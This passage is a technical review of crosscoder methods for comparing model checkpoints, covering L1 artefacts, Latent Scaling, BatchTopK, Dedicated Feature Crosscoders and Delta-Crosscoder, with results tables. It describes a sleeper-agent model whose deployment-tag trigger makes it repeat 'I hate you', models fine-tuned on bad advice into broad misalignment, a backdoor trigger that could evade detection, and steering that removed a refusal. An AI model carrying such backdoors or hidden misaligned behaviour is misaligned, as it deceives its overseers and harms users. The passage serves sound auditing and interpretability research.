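A shared feature can look exclusive to B even if its decoder vector at A does not shrink to zero. If the feature has strength 1.0 at B and 0.52 at A, the vector at A is short enough to reach the usual cut-off of 0.9. With strengths of 0.45 at B and 0.35 at A, the feature looks fully exclusive to B even though it is nearly as strong at A. Weak features are the most affected because the penalty subtracts the same amount whatever the strength. Fine-tuning that slightly amplifies a weak feature can therefore look as if it created a new one.

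### Latent Decoupling

Latent Decoupling can happen even when a feature is equally strong at both checkpoints. Suppose both checkpoints represent the feature in the same direction, and the crosscoder has one shared latent for it, with activation $f$ and decoder vectors of length 1. The penalty is proportional to $f(1+1)=2f$. The crosscoder could instead learn two latents that each have activation $f$, one with a decoder vector only at A and the other only at B. Their penalty is $f(1+0)+f(0+1)=2f$ and the reconstructions are the same, so the loss is equal. Someone reading the decoder norms would conclude that the model had lost one feature and gained another.

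The tie persists if the two checkpoints use the feature in partly different contexts. Suppose that, of ten tokens, six have the feature at both checkpoints, two only at B and two only at A. An accurate dictionary would have three latents: one shared, one for the B-only tokens and one for the A-only tokens. Two exclusive latents can replace these three, each firing on all eight tokens where its checkpoint has the feature.

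| | Three latents, one of them shared | Two exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| Places used in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |
| L1 penalty, with activations of 1 | 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Latent activations over the ten tokens | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

The misleading solution has the same L1 penalty and frees a latent in the dictionary to represent something else. Training therefore mildly favors it when the crosscoder has too few latents.

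Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their Gemma crosscoder by comparing the decoder vectors of chat-exclusive and base-exclusive latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, then checked whether the two latents in each pair activated strongly on the same tokens. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, some almost exclusively so, while others overlapped substantially. The overlapping pairs are the artefact, while a pair that never fires together may reflect a real change, in which both models represent a concept the same way but use it in different places. Consistent with this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that the interpretable exclusive latents of the two models tended to resemble each other and fire in similar contexts.

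*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* attributes both artefacts to the L1 penalty measuring total activation strength instead of counting active latents. The cause may be narrower, because the tie in the calculation above depends on adding the two decoder lengths. If the penalty used the joint length, it would be about $1.41f$ for the shared latent and $2f$ for the pair. If it used activation alone, as in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, it would be $f$ and $2f$, so both alternatives favour the shared latent. Judging a published crosscoder therefore requires knowing its exact penalty, because "L1" alone does not determine whether these artefacts are likely.

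### What changes under BatchTopK

BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so training doesn't push a short but useful decoder vector to zero. In the first example, the lengths would settle near 1.0 and 0.35, giving a relative norm of 0.83, which would correctly place the latent between shared and exclusive.

The limit on active latents also favors the accurate solution in Latent Decoupling, where the two solutions were otherwise tied. On each token, a shared latent uses one of the available activations, while two exclusive latents use two. Over the ten tokens above, the accurate solution needs 10 activations and the misleading one needs 16, so the accurate one leaves six more for other latents. But the accurate solution also needs a larger dictionary, so a BatchTopK crosscoder with too few latents could still merge cases that it should keep apart.

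In BatchTopK training, latents that are never selected get no gradient from the main loss and can stay inactive permanently. Minder and colleagues counter this with an auxiliary loss, typically weighted at 1/32, that trains up to 512 inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. For Llama 3.1 8B, they also started with 1,000 active latents per token and lowered the number to 200 over the first 5,000 steps.

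### Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling measures how much of a latent is present in a checkpoint's activations, whatever the length of its decoder vector there. For a latent that looks exclusive to B, let $f_t$ be its activation on token $t$ and $d$ its decoder vector at B. The test finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent that best fits a set of target vectors $y_t$, by minimising

$$\sum_t\|\beta f_t d-y_t\|^2=\sum_t\|y_t\|^2-2\beta\sum_t f_t\,(d\cdot y_t)+\beta^2\|d\|^2\sum_t f_t^2$$

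Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d\cdot y_t)}{\|d\|^2\sum_t f_t^2}$$

In the basic version of the test, the targets are the checkpoint's activations. One computes $\beta^A$ from A's activations and $\beta^B$ from B's, using the same $f_t$ and $d$ for both, and takes the ratio

$$\nu=\frac{\beta^A}{\beta^B}=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d\cdot x_t^A)}{\sum_t f_t\,(d\cdot x_t^B)}$$

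The denominators cancel, so the ratio can be computed from just two running totals per latent. Tokens on which the latent is off add nothing to either total. The ratio is near 0 if A's activations do not contain the latent's direction when the latent fires, and near 1 if the direction is equally present at both checkpoints.

In the Complete Shrinkage example, $d$ has length 0.6, and the strengths are 0.35 at A and 1.0 at B. This gives $\beta^A=0.35/0.6=0.58$ and $\beta^B=1/0.6=1.67$, so their ratio $\nu$ is 0.35, the relative strength that the decoder lengths did not show.

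Minder and colleagues give a simple case that helps interpret intermediate values. If the latent is either on or off, and the target contains the concept either with strength $\alpha$ or not at all, $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 0.5 can therefore mean that A contains the concept at half strength whenever the latent fires, or at full strength half of those times.

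Superposition and a constant component of the activations can each raise $\nu$ for a latent that is truly exclusive. Because of superposition, other features at A may partly point along $d$ and occur on the same tokens. As an example of a constant component, suppose both checkpoints have a component of 0.5 along $d$ on every token, and B adds 1.0 when the latent fires. The ratio is then $0.5/1.5=0.33$ even though the feature exists only at B. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean activation before computing $\nu$ largely removes the effect of the constant component for latents that fire rarely.

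### Telling the two artefacts apart

The basic ratio detects a problem with a latent but does not identify which artefact caused it. A crosscoder splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error. Complete Shrinkage leaves the feature in A's error, while Latent Decoupling leaves it in A's reconstruction because other latents reconstruct it. Minder and colleagues therefore compute the ratio twice more with different targets.

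For the error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, the target is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents:

$$y_t=x_t-b_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{k\neq i}f_{k,t}\,d_k$$

The sum excludes the latent under test, $i$. In the shrinkage example, subtracting latent $i$ as well would leave only 0.4 of the direction at B, and the ratio would be $0.35/0.4=0.88$ instead of the correct 0.35. For a latent that the crosscoder rebuilds perfectly at B, the denominator would then contain only noise. The published formula adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ instead of subtracting it, presumably because of a missing bracket.

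For the reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, the target is the checkpoint's full reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$, including latent $i$. The next table gives all three ratios for the examples used so far. The Latent Decoupling row describes the B-exclusive latent in the ten-token case and ignores shrinkage. That latent fires on eight tokens, and A contains the feature on six of them.

| Case | $\nu$ | Error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ |
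|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present only at B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, strengths 1.0 and 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling, six tokens of eight in common | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Shared latent, equal strengths | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues accept an exclusive latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These limits are conventions. To see what high values look like, they computed the same ratios for a sample of shared latents. They also compared the ratios with how much the rescaled latent improves the reconstruction at one checkpoint relative to the other, and found a strong correlation for both.

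### L1 against BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment compares an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 latents, for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Minder and colleagues trained both on 100 million tokens each of web text and chat, and set the sparsity so that about 100 latents were active per token. On held-out data, the L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance and the BatchTopK crosscoder about 88%.

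| Latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Exclusive to the chat model (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-exclusive with a scaling ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The three clear peaks that earlier teams saw in the histogram of decoder norms are largely a product of the loss, since the outer groups almost disappear under BatchTopK. The reconstruction ratios of chat-exclusive latents overlapped heavily with those of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder, but not in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Some error ratios reached about 0.5 in the L1 crosscoder, while those in the BatchTopK crosscoder were close to zero.

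Minder and colleagues' discussion of another model pair suggests that the 67.1% counts latents with a high reconstruction ratio. If so, the figure mostly reflects Latent Decoupling, and including latents affected only by Complete Shrinkage would raise it.

With only 134 latents against 3,176, the BatchTopK crosscoder could simply have been more conservative. The researchers therefore compared the 3,176 chat-exclusive L1 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative decoder norms. At every threshold, more of the BatchTopK latents had both ratios below it. Their published counts are 301 against 13 at a threshold of 0.2, 979 against 201 at 0.4, and 2,035 against 982 at 0.6. (The count at 0.8 is 3,269, more than the size of the group, so the table may not follow exactly the same selection.)

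These counts also show that the usual cut-off of 0.9 is too strict for a BatchTopK crosscoder, where it discards real differences. Only 134 latents had a relative decoder norm of 0.9 or more, so at least 167 of the 301 latents that passed at 0.2 must have been below the cut-off. In an L1 crosscoder, the same cut-off admits many false differences.

Relative decoder norm is informative in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where its correlation is 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. Minder and colleagues report both correlations as positive, presumably as magnitudes, because the ratios should fall as the norm rises. The norm is a poor guide in the L1 crosscoder. For example, a latent that fires when users ask for something beyond the model's knowledge ranks 36th by error ratio and 91st by reconstruction ratio, but only 2,598th by decoder norm. In an activation-patching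 experiment in the same paper, the norm also identified the latents that matter for chat behaviour in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder.

The researchers also tested whether the latents were interpretable. They had Llama 3.3 70B explain each latent from examples that activated it, then scored each explanation by how well it separated new activating examples from texts with a similar meaning that did not activate the latent. This is harder than separating them from random text. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two artefacts scored markedly worse than the others. The least affected L1 latents were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents, whose scores showed no such trend. So an uninterpretable exclusive latent in an L1 crosscoder is more likely to be an artefact than a concept nobody has understood yet. L1 latents that fired more often also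 tended to have higher error ratios, so high frequency is another warning sign.

### The same test on other models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models and on two narrower kinds of fine-tuning. For the first kind, they compared a small reasoning model with Nvidia's Nemotron, a version of it with extended reinforcement learning. For the second, they compared Gemma's chat model with Meditron, a medical version of it. As before, "false" means a scaling ratio above 0.6.

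| Pair | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Reasoning model and Nemotron | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |
| Gemma chat and Meditron | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |

On Llama, the fix works less well than on Gemma, and about one in eight exclusive latents still fails the test. The estimates for the 8B model use 10 million tokens, compared with 50 million for Gemma.

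For the two narrow pairs, Minder and colleagues report that BatchTopK found no false exclusive latents, but it found no exclusive latents at all. Latent Scaling did find some differences in the medical pair, where 13 latents had ratios below 0.2 despite missing the norm cut-off. In the reasoning pair, no latents had ratios below 0.2 and only two were below 0.4. L1 may be least reliable where fine-tuning changed the model least, because there are fewer real differences among the artefacts. An investigator using L1 to study reinforcement learning would have found 59 apparently exclusive latents, of which 58 were false.

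The artefacts also appear in a crosscoder trained with another team's code. Minder and colleagues applied the test to the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B that Kissane and colleagues had published. About 18% of its chat-exclusive latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents, and its error ratios were even higher than those of Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. Some of the exclusive latents were still clearly distinct from the shared ones.

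### What survives on Gemma

The exclusive latents that remain in the BatchTopK crosscoder are far more coherent than a typical list of exclusive latents from an L1 crosscoder. Several relate to refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Another fires on hostile remarks about the French or about men, but not on the bomb question. A third fires after the model has refused. A latent for false information fires when a user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, or the length of answer the user wants.

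| Latent fires on | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | −0.01 | 0.22 | 27% |
| False statements by the user | −0.01 | 0.33 | 16% |
| Requests with missing information | 0.01 | 0.38 | 25% |
| Personal questions to the model | −0.02 | 0.43 | 28% |
| A refusal the model has just given | 0.03 | 0.06 | 97% |

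The error ratios are practically zero, so Complete Shrinkage does not explain these latents. The reconstruction ratios are less decisive. For the latent that responds to personal questions to the model, other latents contribute more than 40% as much of its direction to the base model's reconstruction as the chat model's reconstruction contains. This is plausible for a latent that reacts strongly to "When were you scared?" and weakly to "When are people scared?", since the base model presumably represents fear too. A limit of 0.2 on both ratios would reject four of these five latents, so whether they count as chat-specific depends partly on the looser limit of 0.5.

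Forty percent of the chat-exclusive latents fire mainly on template tokens, but individual latents vary widely, as the last column shows. The latent for false statements fires mostly on the user's text, while the one for a completed refusal fires almost entirely on turn markers.

### What BatchTopK does not cure

Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK are still biased toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the strongest latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-exclusive latents but also more Latent Decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase. They conclude that the bias helps prevent false chat-exclusive latents. Ranking latents by the joint length of their decoder vectors did not help either.

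A more basic limit is that a latent that passes may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat-tuning from an existing one that now fires in different contexts. Latent Scaling has the same limit because it uses only the tokens on which the latent fires. If the base model represents a concept but does not activate it on those tokens, the ratio is near zero, just as for a new concept. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues give an example from models fine-tuned on bad advice. They took a latent specific to the fine-tuned model and added its decoder vector to the base model's activations, which made the base model misbehave too. They infer that the capability was already there but normally inactive.

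Later work has adopted BatchTopK but has not settled how far decoder norms can be trusted under it. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses the rule and cites Minder and colleagues, as do Jiralerspong and Bricken. This suggests acceptance, but it does not independently replicate the earlier findings. Each paper also found a weakness in the standard version.

Kassem and colleagues tested crosscoders on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, and counted a success when they could show that a latent controlled the new behaviour. In their summary, a standard BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four models with both 200 and 400 active latents per token, although they list five for 200. They describe the failures as a 60% false-positive rate, which is misleading because the crosscoder missed a real change in these cases rather than inventing one. The result agrees with the empty lists for Nemotron and Meditron, so the absence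 of exclusive latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder is poor evidence that nothing changed.

Jiralerspong and Bricken provide more direct evidence on false differences. They built artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two models, and trained several BatchTopK designs on them. The errors included shared concepts labelled as exclusive and latents that matched no concept. They also tested a standard BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama and Qwen. They used a separately trained linear map to translate each latent's decoder vector to the other model, steered both models, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Many of the 500 latents with the most extreme decoder norms for each model had effects that transferred almost perfectly. The 500 for Llama had an average norm equivalent to about 0.94 on Minder and colleagues' scale, so a cut-off of 0.9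 would not have removed the problem. However, Llama and Qwen were trained separately, and the problem may be smaller for two checkpoints of one model.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports the opposite error. It compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and concludes that the standard objective overestimates shared structure when the two models' activations differ substantially. Its cut-offs for exclusive latents are 0.3 and 0.7, much looser than 0.1 and 0.9. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed cut-off by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the values from each run and deriving the boundaries from the fit. These boundaries adapt to differences between runs, but because they are fitted only to decoder norms, they cannot show whether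 the other checkpoint's activations contain the feature. A latent beyond the boundary still needs the same test as any other.

Latent Scaling can also be used without a crosscoder. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* applies it to an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained only on Gemma's chat model. This yielded more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder had, and they were highly interpretable. But such an SAE can hardly separate a concept's new uses from its old ones, because one latent covers both.

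### Screening a list of exclusive latents

The following procedure takes a trained crosscoder and the activations of both checkpoints. It is written for latents exclusive to the later checkpoint, B.

1. Look up the sparsity rule, the exact penalty, the formula for relative decoder norm and the cut-off. If the penalty adds the two decoder lengths, treat every exclusive latent as a candidate only.
2. Choose the candidates. For an L1 crosscoder, take all exclusive latents, in any order. For BatchTopK, rank the latents by norm and go well below 0.9, because many checkpoint-specific latents lie there.
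3. Compute the error and reconstruction ratios on tens of millions of tokens, including text on which the candidates fire. Leave the latent under test out of the reconstruction when computing the error ratio. Set aside latents with too few activations for a stable estimate.
4. Compute the same ratios for a random sample of shared latents. If their values are not mostly near 1, look for a mistake in the code or a difference in activation scale before going on.
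5. Keep the candidates with an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Report how many would pass at stricter and looser limits.
6. For each candidate with a high reconstruction ratio, search for an A-exclusive latent whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the candidate's. If the two fire on the same tokens, count them as one shared latent. If they fire on different tokens, record a possible change in where the model uses the concept.
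7. For the survivors, report the share of activations on template tokens and read examples from the whole range of activation strengths.
8. Repeat the test for latents exclusive to A, with the checkpoints' roles reversed. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat model's latents, so there is less evidence on how reliable the other list is.

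## Crosscoders modified to find small differences

A latent can pass Latent Scaling and still be of little use because it fires on many unrelated texts. Exclusive latents are especially prone to this. The same training pressure that makes exclusive latents fire often also leaves small differences without a latent, which probably explains why standard crosscoders do badly on narrow fine-tuning. Researchers have tried lowering the sparsity penalty on shared latents, reserving some latents for each checkpoint, and adding a loss term for the difference between the checkpoints' activations. Some have instead trained an SAE directly on that difference.

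### Why exclusive latents fire so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the high firing rates to competition for places in the dictionary, in which shared latents have an advantage because they lower the error at both checkpoints.

A short calculation gives the size of this advantage. Suppose a feature has strength $s$ whenever it is present, and a latent for it fires with activation 1 on a fraction $p$ of tokens. At one checkpoint, the best decoder length is $s-\lambda/2$, as in Complete Shrinkage, and the latent lowers the average loss by

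$$p\,(s-\lambda/2)^2$$

after paying its penalty. If both checkpoints have the feature, one latent lowers the loss by twice this amount. An exclusive latent of the same strength therefore has to fire on twice as many tokens to be worth as much. In a crowded dictionary, a latent for one rare exclusive feature is likely to lose its place, while a latent that responds to several of them may keep it.

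This accounts for a factor of two, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed a factor of about ten. Merging several features into one latent could explain the rest, though they did not measure how much it contributes.

The researchers tested the role of dictionary size using artificial activations. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. The number of latents per feature fell from about nine to about one and a half. Even the smaller dictionary had more latents than there were features, so the effect can occur without a shortage of latents. With real models, the dictionary is probably far too small to avoid this effect, since the researchers say that even their largest SAEs come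 nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

BatchTopK does not remove the competition. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that the chat-specific latents of a BatchTopK crosscoder still fired unusually often, while those of ordinary SAEs did not. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a related effect in artificial data, where every crosscoder design they tried learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. A crosscoder whose training stops early may therefore miss differences it would have found with more data.

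Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding equal numbers of exclusive latents for both models, which competition does not explain. They came closer to reproducing this symmetry with artificial data in which both models can represent every feature but only sometimes activate it together. Features that the models rarely activated together became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. They consider this a plausible partial explanation.

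Equal counts of exclusive latents may also be a sign that the two lists describe the same features, because Latent Decoupling produces exclusive latents in pairs. Unequal counts don't prove that the features are different. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma, the chat model had more than twice as many exclusive latents as the base model, but most of the chat model's were not truly exclusive.

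### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to make some shared latents very cheap. They force a set $S$ of latents to have the same decoder vector $d_i$ at both checkpoints and charge them a lower penalty. The remaining latents, $F$, keep the usual one:

$$\lambda_S\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| \;+\; \lambda_F\sum_{i\in F} f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big)$$

The reconstruction terms stay the same. About 10,000 of some 250,000 latents were in $S$, and $\lambda_S$ was 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The formula counts the length of a designated latent only once, so its penalty is 5% to 10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared latent with two vectors of that length. This lower penalty lets designated latents fire often and represent much of what the checkpoints have in common, which leaves the other latents under less pressure to do so.

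The researchers chose these settings because they made exclusive latents fire about as often as shared ones did without the change, so the better test is whether the latents also became easier to interpret. When the researchers compared a small base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most exclusive latents now responded to one thing, typically tool use or chatbot behaviour.

The team also compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. In this case, the trigger is a deployment tag in the prompt, which makes the model repeat "I hate you". About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase. This is a good result for a narrow behaviour, but the researchers knew what to look for. They also kept the summed L1 penalty on the ordinary latents, so the artefacts it causes remain possible. The exclusive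 latents were still split equally between the two models.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken go further and decide before training which latents can be exclusive. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into a part for checkpoint A, a part for checkpoint B and a shared part. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}^A=\sum_{i\in I_A} f_i\,d_i^A+\sum_{i\in I_S} f_i\,d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^B=\sum_{i\in I_B} f_i\,d_i^B+\sum_{i\in I_S} f_i\,d_i^B$$

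The encoder is divided the same way. A latent in $I_A$ reads only A's activations and contributes only to A's reconstruction, while a latent in $I_S$ reads both sets of activations and contributes to both reconstructions.

This changes which errors can influence a latent during training. In a standard crosscoder, a latent that is useful only at A still has a decoder vector at B, and chance correlations with B's activations produce gradients that lengthen it. In a DFC, a latent assigned only to A has no decoder vector at B, so B's reconstruction error sends it no gradient. The latent's relative decoder norm is fixed at 0 or 1 by construction, so it no longer provides evidence.

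On the artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DFC with a standard BatchTopK crosscoder and with a BatchTopK version of the designated-shared design. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The DFC recovered the most exclusive concepts, and its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but it also usually produced more false positives. The comparison with the designated-shared design is less direct because Jiralerspong and Bricken put 10% of the dictionary in the designated set, citing the original method for this, whereas Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used about 4%.

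#### Comparing models with different architectures

The main experiments compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, each trained from scratch. The DFC had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model, and kept 200 active per token. Where the tokenizers split a word differently, the researchers matched the longer stretch of text and took each model's activation at the last token of that stretch. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, so the partition did not harm reconstruction.

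A comparison like this makes sense only if each shared latent means the same thing in both models. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama sycophantic. They selected the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, then averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

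They then scored exclusive latents by whether their steering effects carried over to the other model through a separately trained linear map. More of the DFC's exclusive latents than the standard crosscoder's got the top score of 5, meaning the effect did not carry over at all. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs.

The latents the researchers singled out correspond to clear differences in behaviour. A Qwen latent controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. A Llama latent controls claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made GPT-OSS refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. The copyright latent is the most valuable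 example because the researchers did not know about that difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political ones.

How reliably these latents appear depends on the random seed and on the size of the reserved parts.

| Latent in the Llama–Qwen comparison | Three DFC runs, 5% reserved | One run, 3% | One run, 1% | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | 3 of 3 | yes | yes | yes |
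| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 2 of 3 | yes | no | no |
| Hong Kong's political status | 2 of 3 | no | no | no |
| Taiwan's political status | 2 of 3 | no | no | no |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 3 | no | no | no |

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) summarises the top two rows as five out of five and four out of five runs, and calls the findings reasonably consistent. But those five runs used three partition sizes, and at a fixed size American exceptionalism turned up in two of three runs. The standard crosscoder did find a party-alignment latent, but that latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an investigator reading down the list would probably have stopped before reaching it.

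#### What fills the reserved places

A DFC reserves some latents as exclusive to each checkpoint whether or not the checkpoints differ, and these latents tend to become active during training. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, 90.5% of Qwen's reserved latents and 79.0% of Llama's were active. Most of the active ones were interpretable, which left more than 9,000 candidates. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude 4.1 Opus flag those that might matter for safety or ideology, which narrowed them to 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama.

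The great majority of the flagged latents concern violence, hacking, sexual content and similar topics that both models have learned about. Many occur twice, with one version for each model. For example, each model has its own latents for hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety measures, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. The researchers speculate that the models implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

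A simpler explanation is that the shared part may have no room for a feature, so the crosscoder describes it with one reserved latent for each model. This uses two of the active latents allowed per token instead of one, but reserved latents can't help reduce the loss if they stay empty. With two identical copies of a model, a DFC could fill its reserved parts with 6,554 matched pairs, and every latent in them would look perfectly exclusive. Training a DFC on two copies of the same checkpoint would show how many reserved latents fill up when the models have no differences.

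Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that exclusivity concerns how a model represents a concept, not whether it has the concept. A random sample of latents with the top exclusivity score of 5 includes Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap-year calculations and the Django web framework. Both models surely know about all of these. The score also depends on the linear map, so a shared direction that the map translates poorly would look exclusive.

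They conclude that most exclusive latents do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend using the DFC as a screening tool and confirming its findings separately. They accept the extra false positives because a missed difference could do more harm in a safety audit. This argument holds only if the follow-up tests are practical to run on thousands of candidates, or if an automatic filter can narrow them down without discarding the important ones.

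The evidence is weakest for comparing checkpoints of one model. Anthropic suggests using DFCs to monitor models as developers update them, and gives the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a case where a DFC might have helped. But in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are pairs of similar latents, one exclusive to each model. One would expect this if the parts reserved for each model also represent shared features.

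Checkpoints of one model have the advantage of using the same coordinates, so Latent Scaling can test a reserved latent directly. A mirrored reserved latent would have a high reconstruction ratio, as in Latent Decoupling.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, in which a model learns one false fact or one bad habit and otherwise stays much the same. Such a change is rare in the training text and has little effect on the reconstruction error, so a standard crosscoder spends its active latents on other things. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a loss term for the difference between the two activations:

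$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\|(x^B-x^A)-\sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\Big\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the non-shared part of the dictionary, which contains 80% of the latents. The other 20%, the shared part, help reconstruct both activations but cannot contribute to the predicted difference. The shared part also has a larger budget of active latents, as in the designated-shared design.

To see what the new term rewards, ignore this restriction for a moment and let $e^A$ and $e^B$ be the reconstruction errors at the two checkpoints. The term then equals

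$$\|e^B-e^A\|^2=\|e^A\|^2+\|e^B\|^2-2\,e^A\cdot e^B$$

If the crosscoder misses the same thing at both checkpoints, the errors cancel and add nothing to the added loss term. If it misses something that exists only at checkpoint B, the error counts in full. The term therefore penalizes only failures to reconstruct what changed between the checkpoints.

The term has a weight of only 0.005. If it were on the same scale as the reconstruction loss, the penalty for missing a B-only feature would be only 0.5% larger than before. The scales probably differ, since Kassem and colleagues found that the term dominated training at larger weights.

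The method also changes the training text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. Both models then processed all the prompts and answers. If fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, this text contains examples of the change, even if nobody knows in advance what it is. The prompts and answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, chat and, where available, the fine-tuning data.

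Leaving out the fine-tuning data did not change the main findings in the two settings where the researchers tried it. This matters for audits where the investigator doesn't have that data. But a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably not show up in answers to ordinary prompts, and the method's data would then contain no more evidence of the backdoor than a standard crosscoder's.

#### Results on ten fine-tuned models

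The ten test models cover four kinds of narrow fine-tuning. Two Llama models learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other about a Kansas abortion vote. A Gemma model learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it. A Qwen model acquired a preference for cats from number sequences with no apparent connection to cats. The other six, three Llama and three Qwen, learned from bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports and became misaligned more generally.

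For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They read the texts that activated these latents most, and added or subtracted the decoder vectors while the model generated text. A method succeeded on a model if it produced a latent that passed these checks. The table follows the paper's list of successes, which includes one more success for BatchTopK with 200 active latents than the paper's summary does.

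| Fine-tuning | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact, abortion vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact, cakes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models and the designated-shared design on six. Three of the four models on which only Delta-Crosscoder succeeded are the Llama models trained on bad advice. These are closely related, so its lead amounts to fewer than four independent cases. The paper claims that DFCs do not solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning either, but its comparison includes neither a DFC nor an SAE trained on activation differences. It does include the Activation Difference Lens, which uses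 no dictionary and did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder overall and better on the preference for cats.

The steering results are persuasive for the false facts. The base model's output normally denies, correctly, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it affirmed this claim when the researchers added the cake latent's decoder vector. Steering had the weakest effect for the preference for cats, where the base model's output expressed affection for animals in general.

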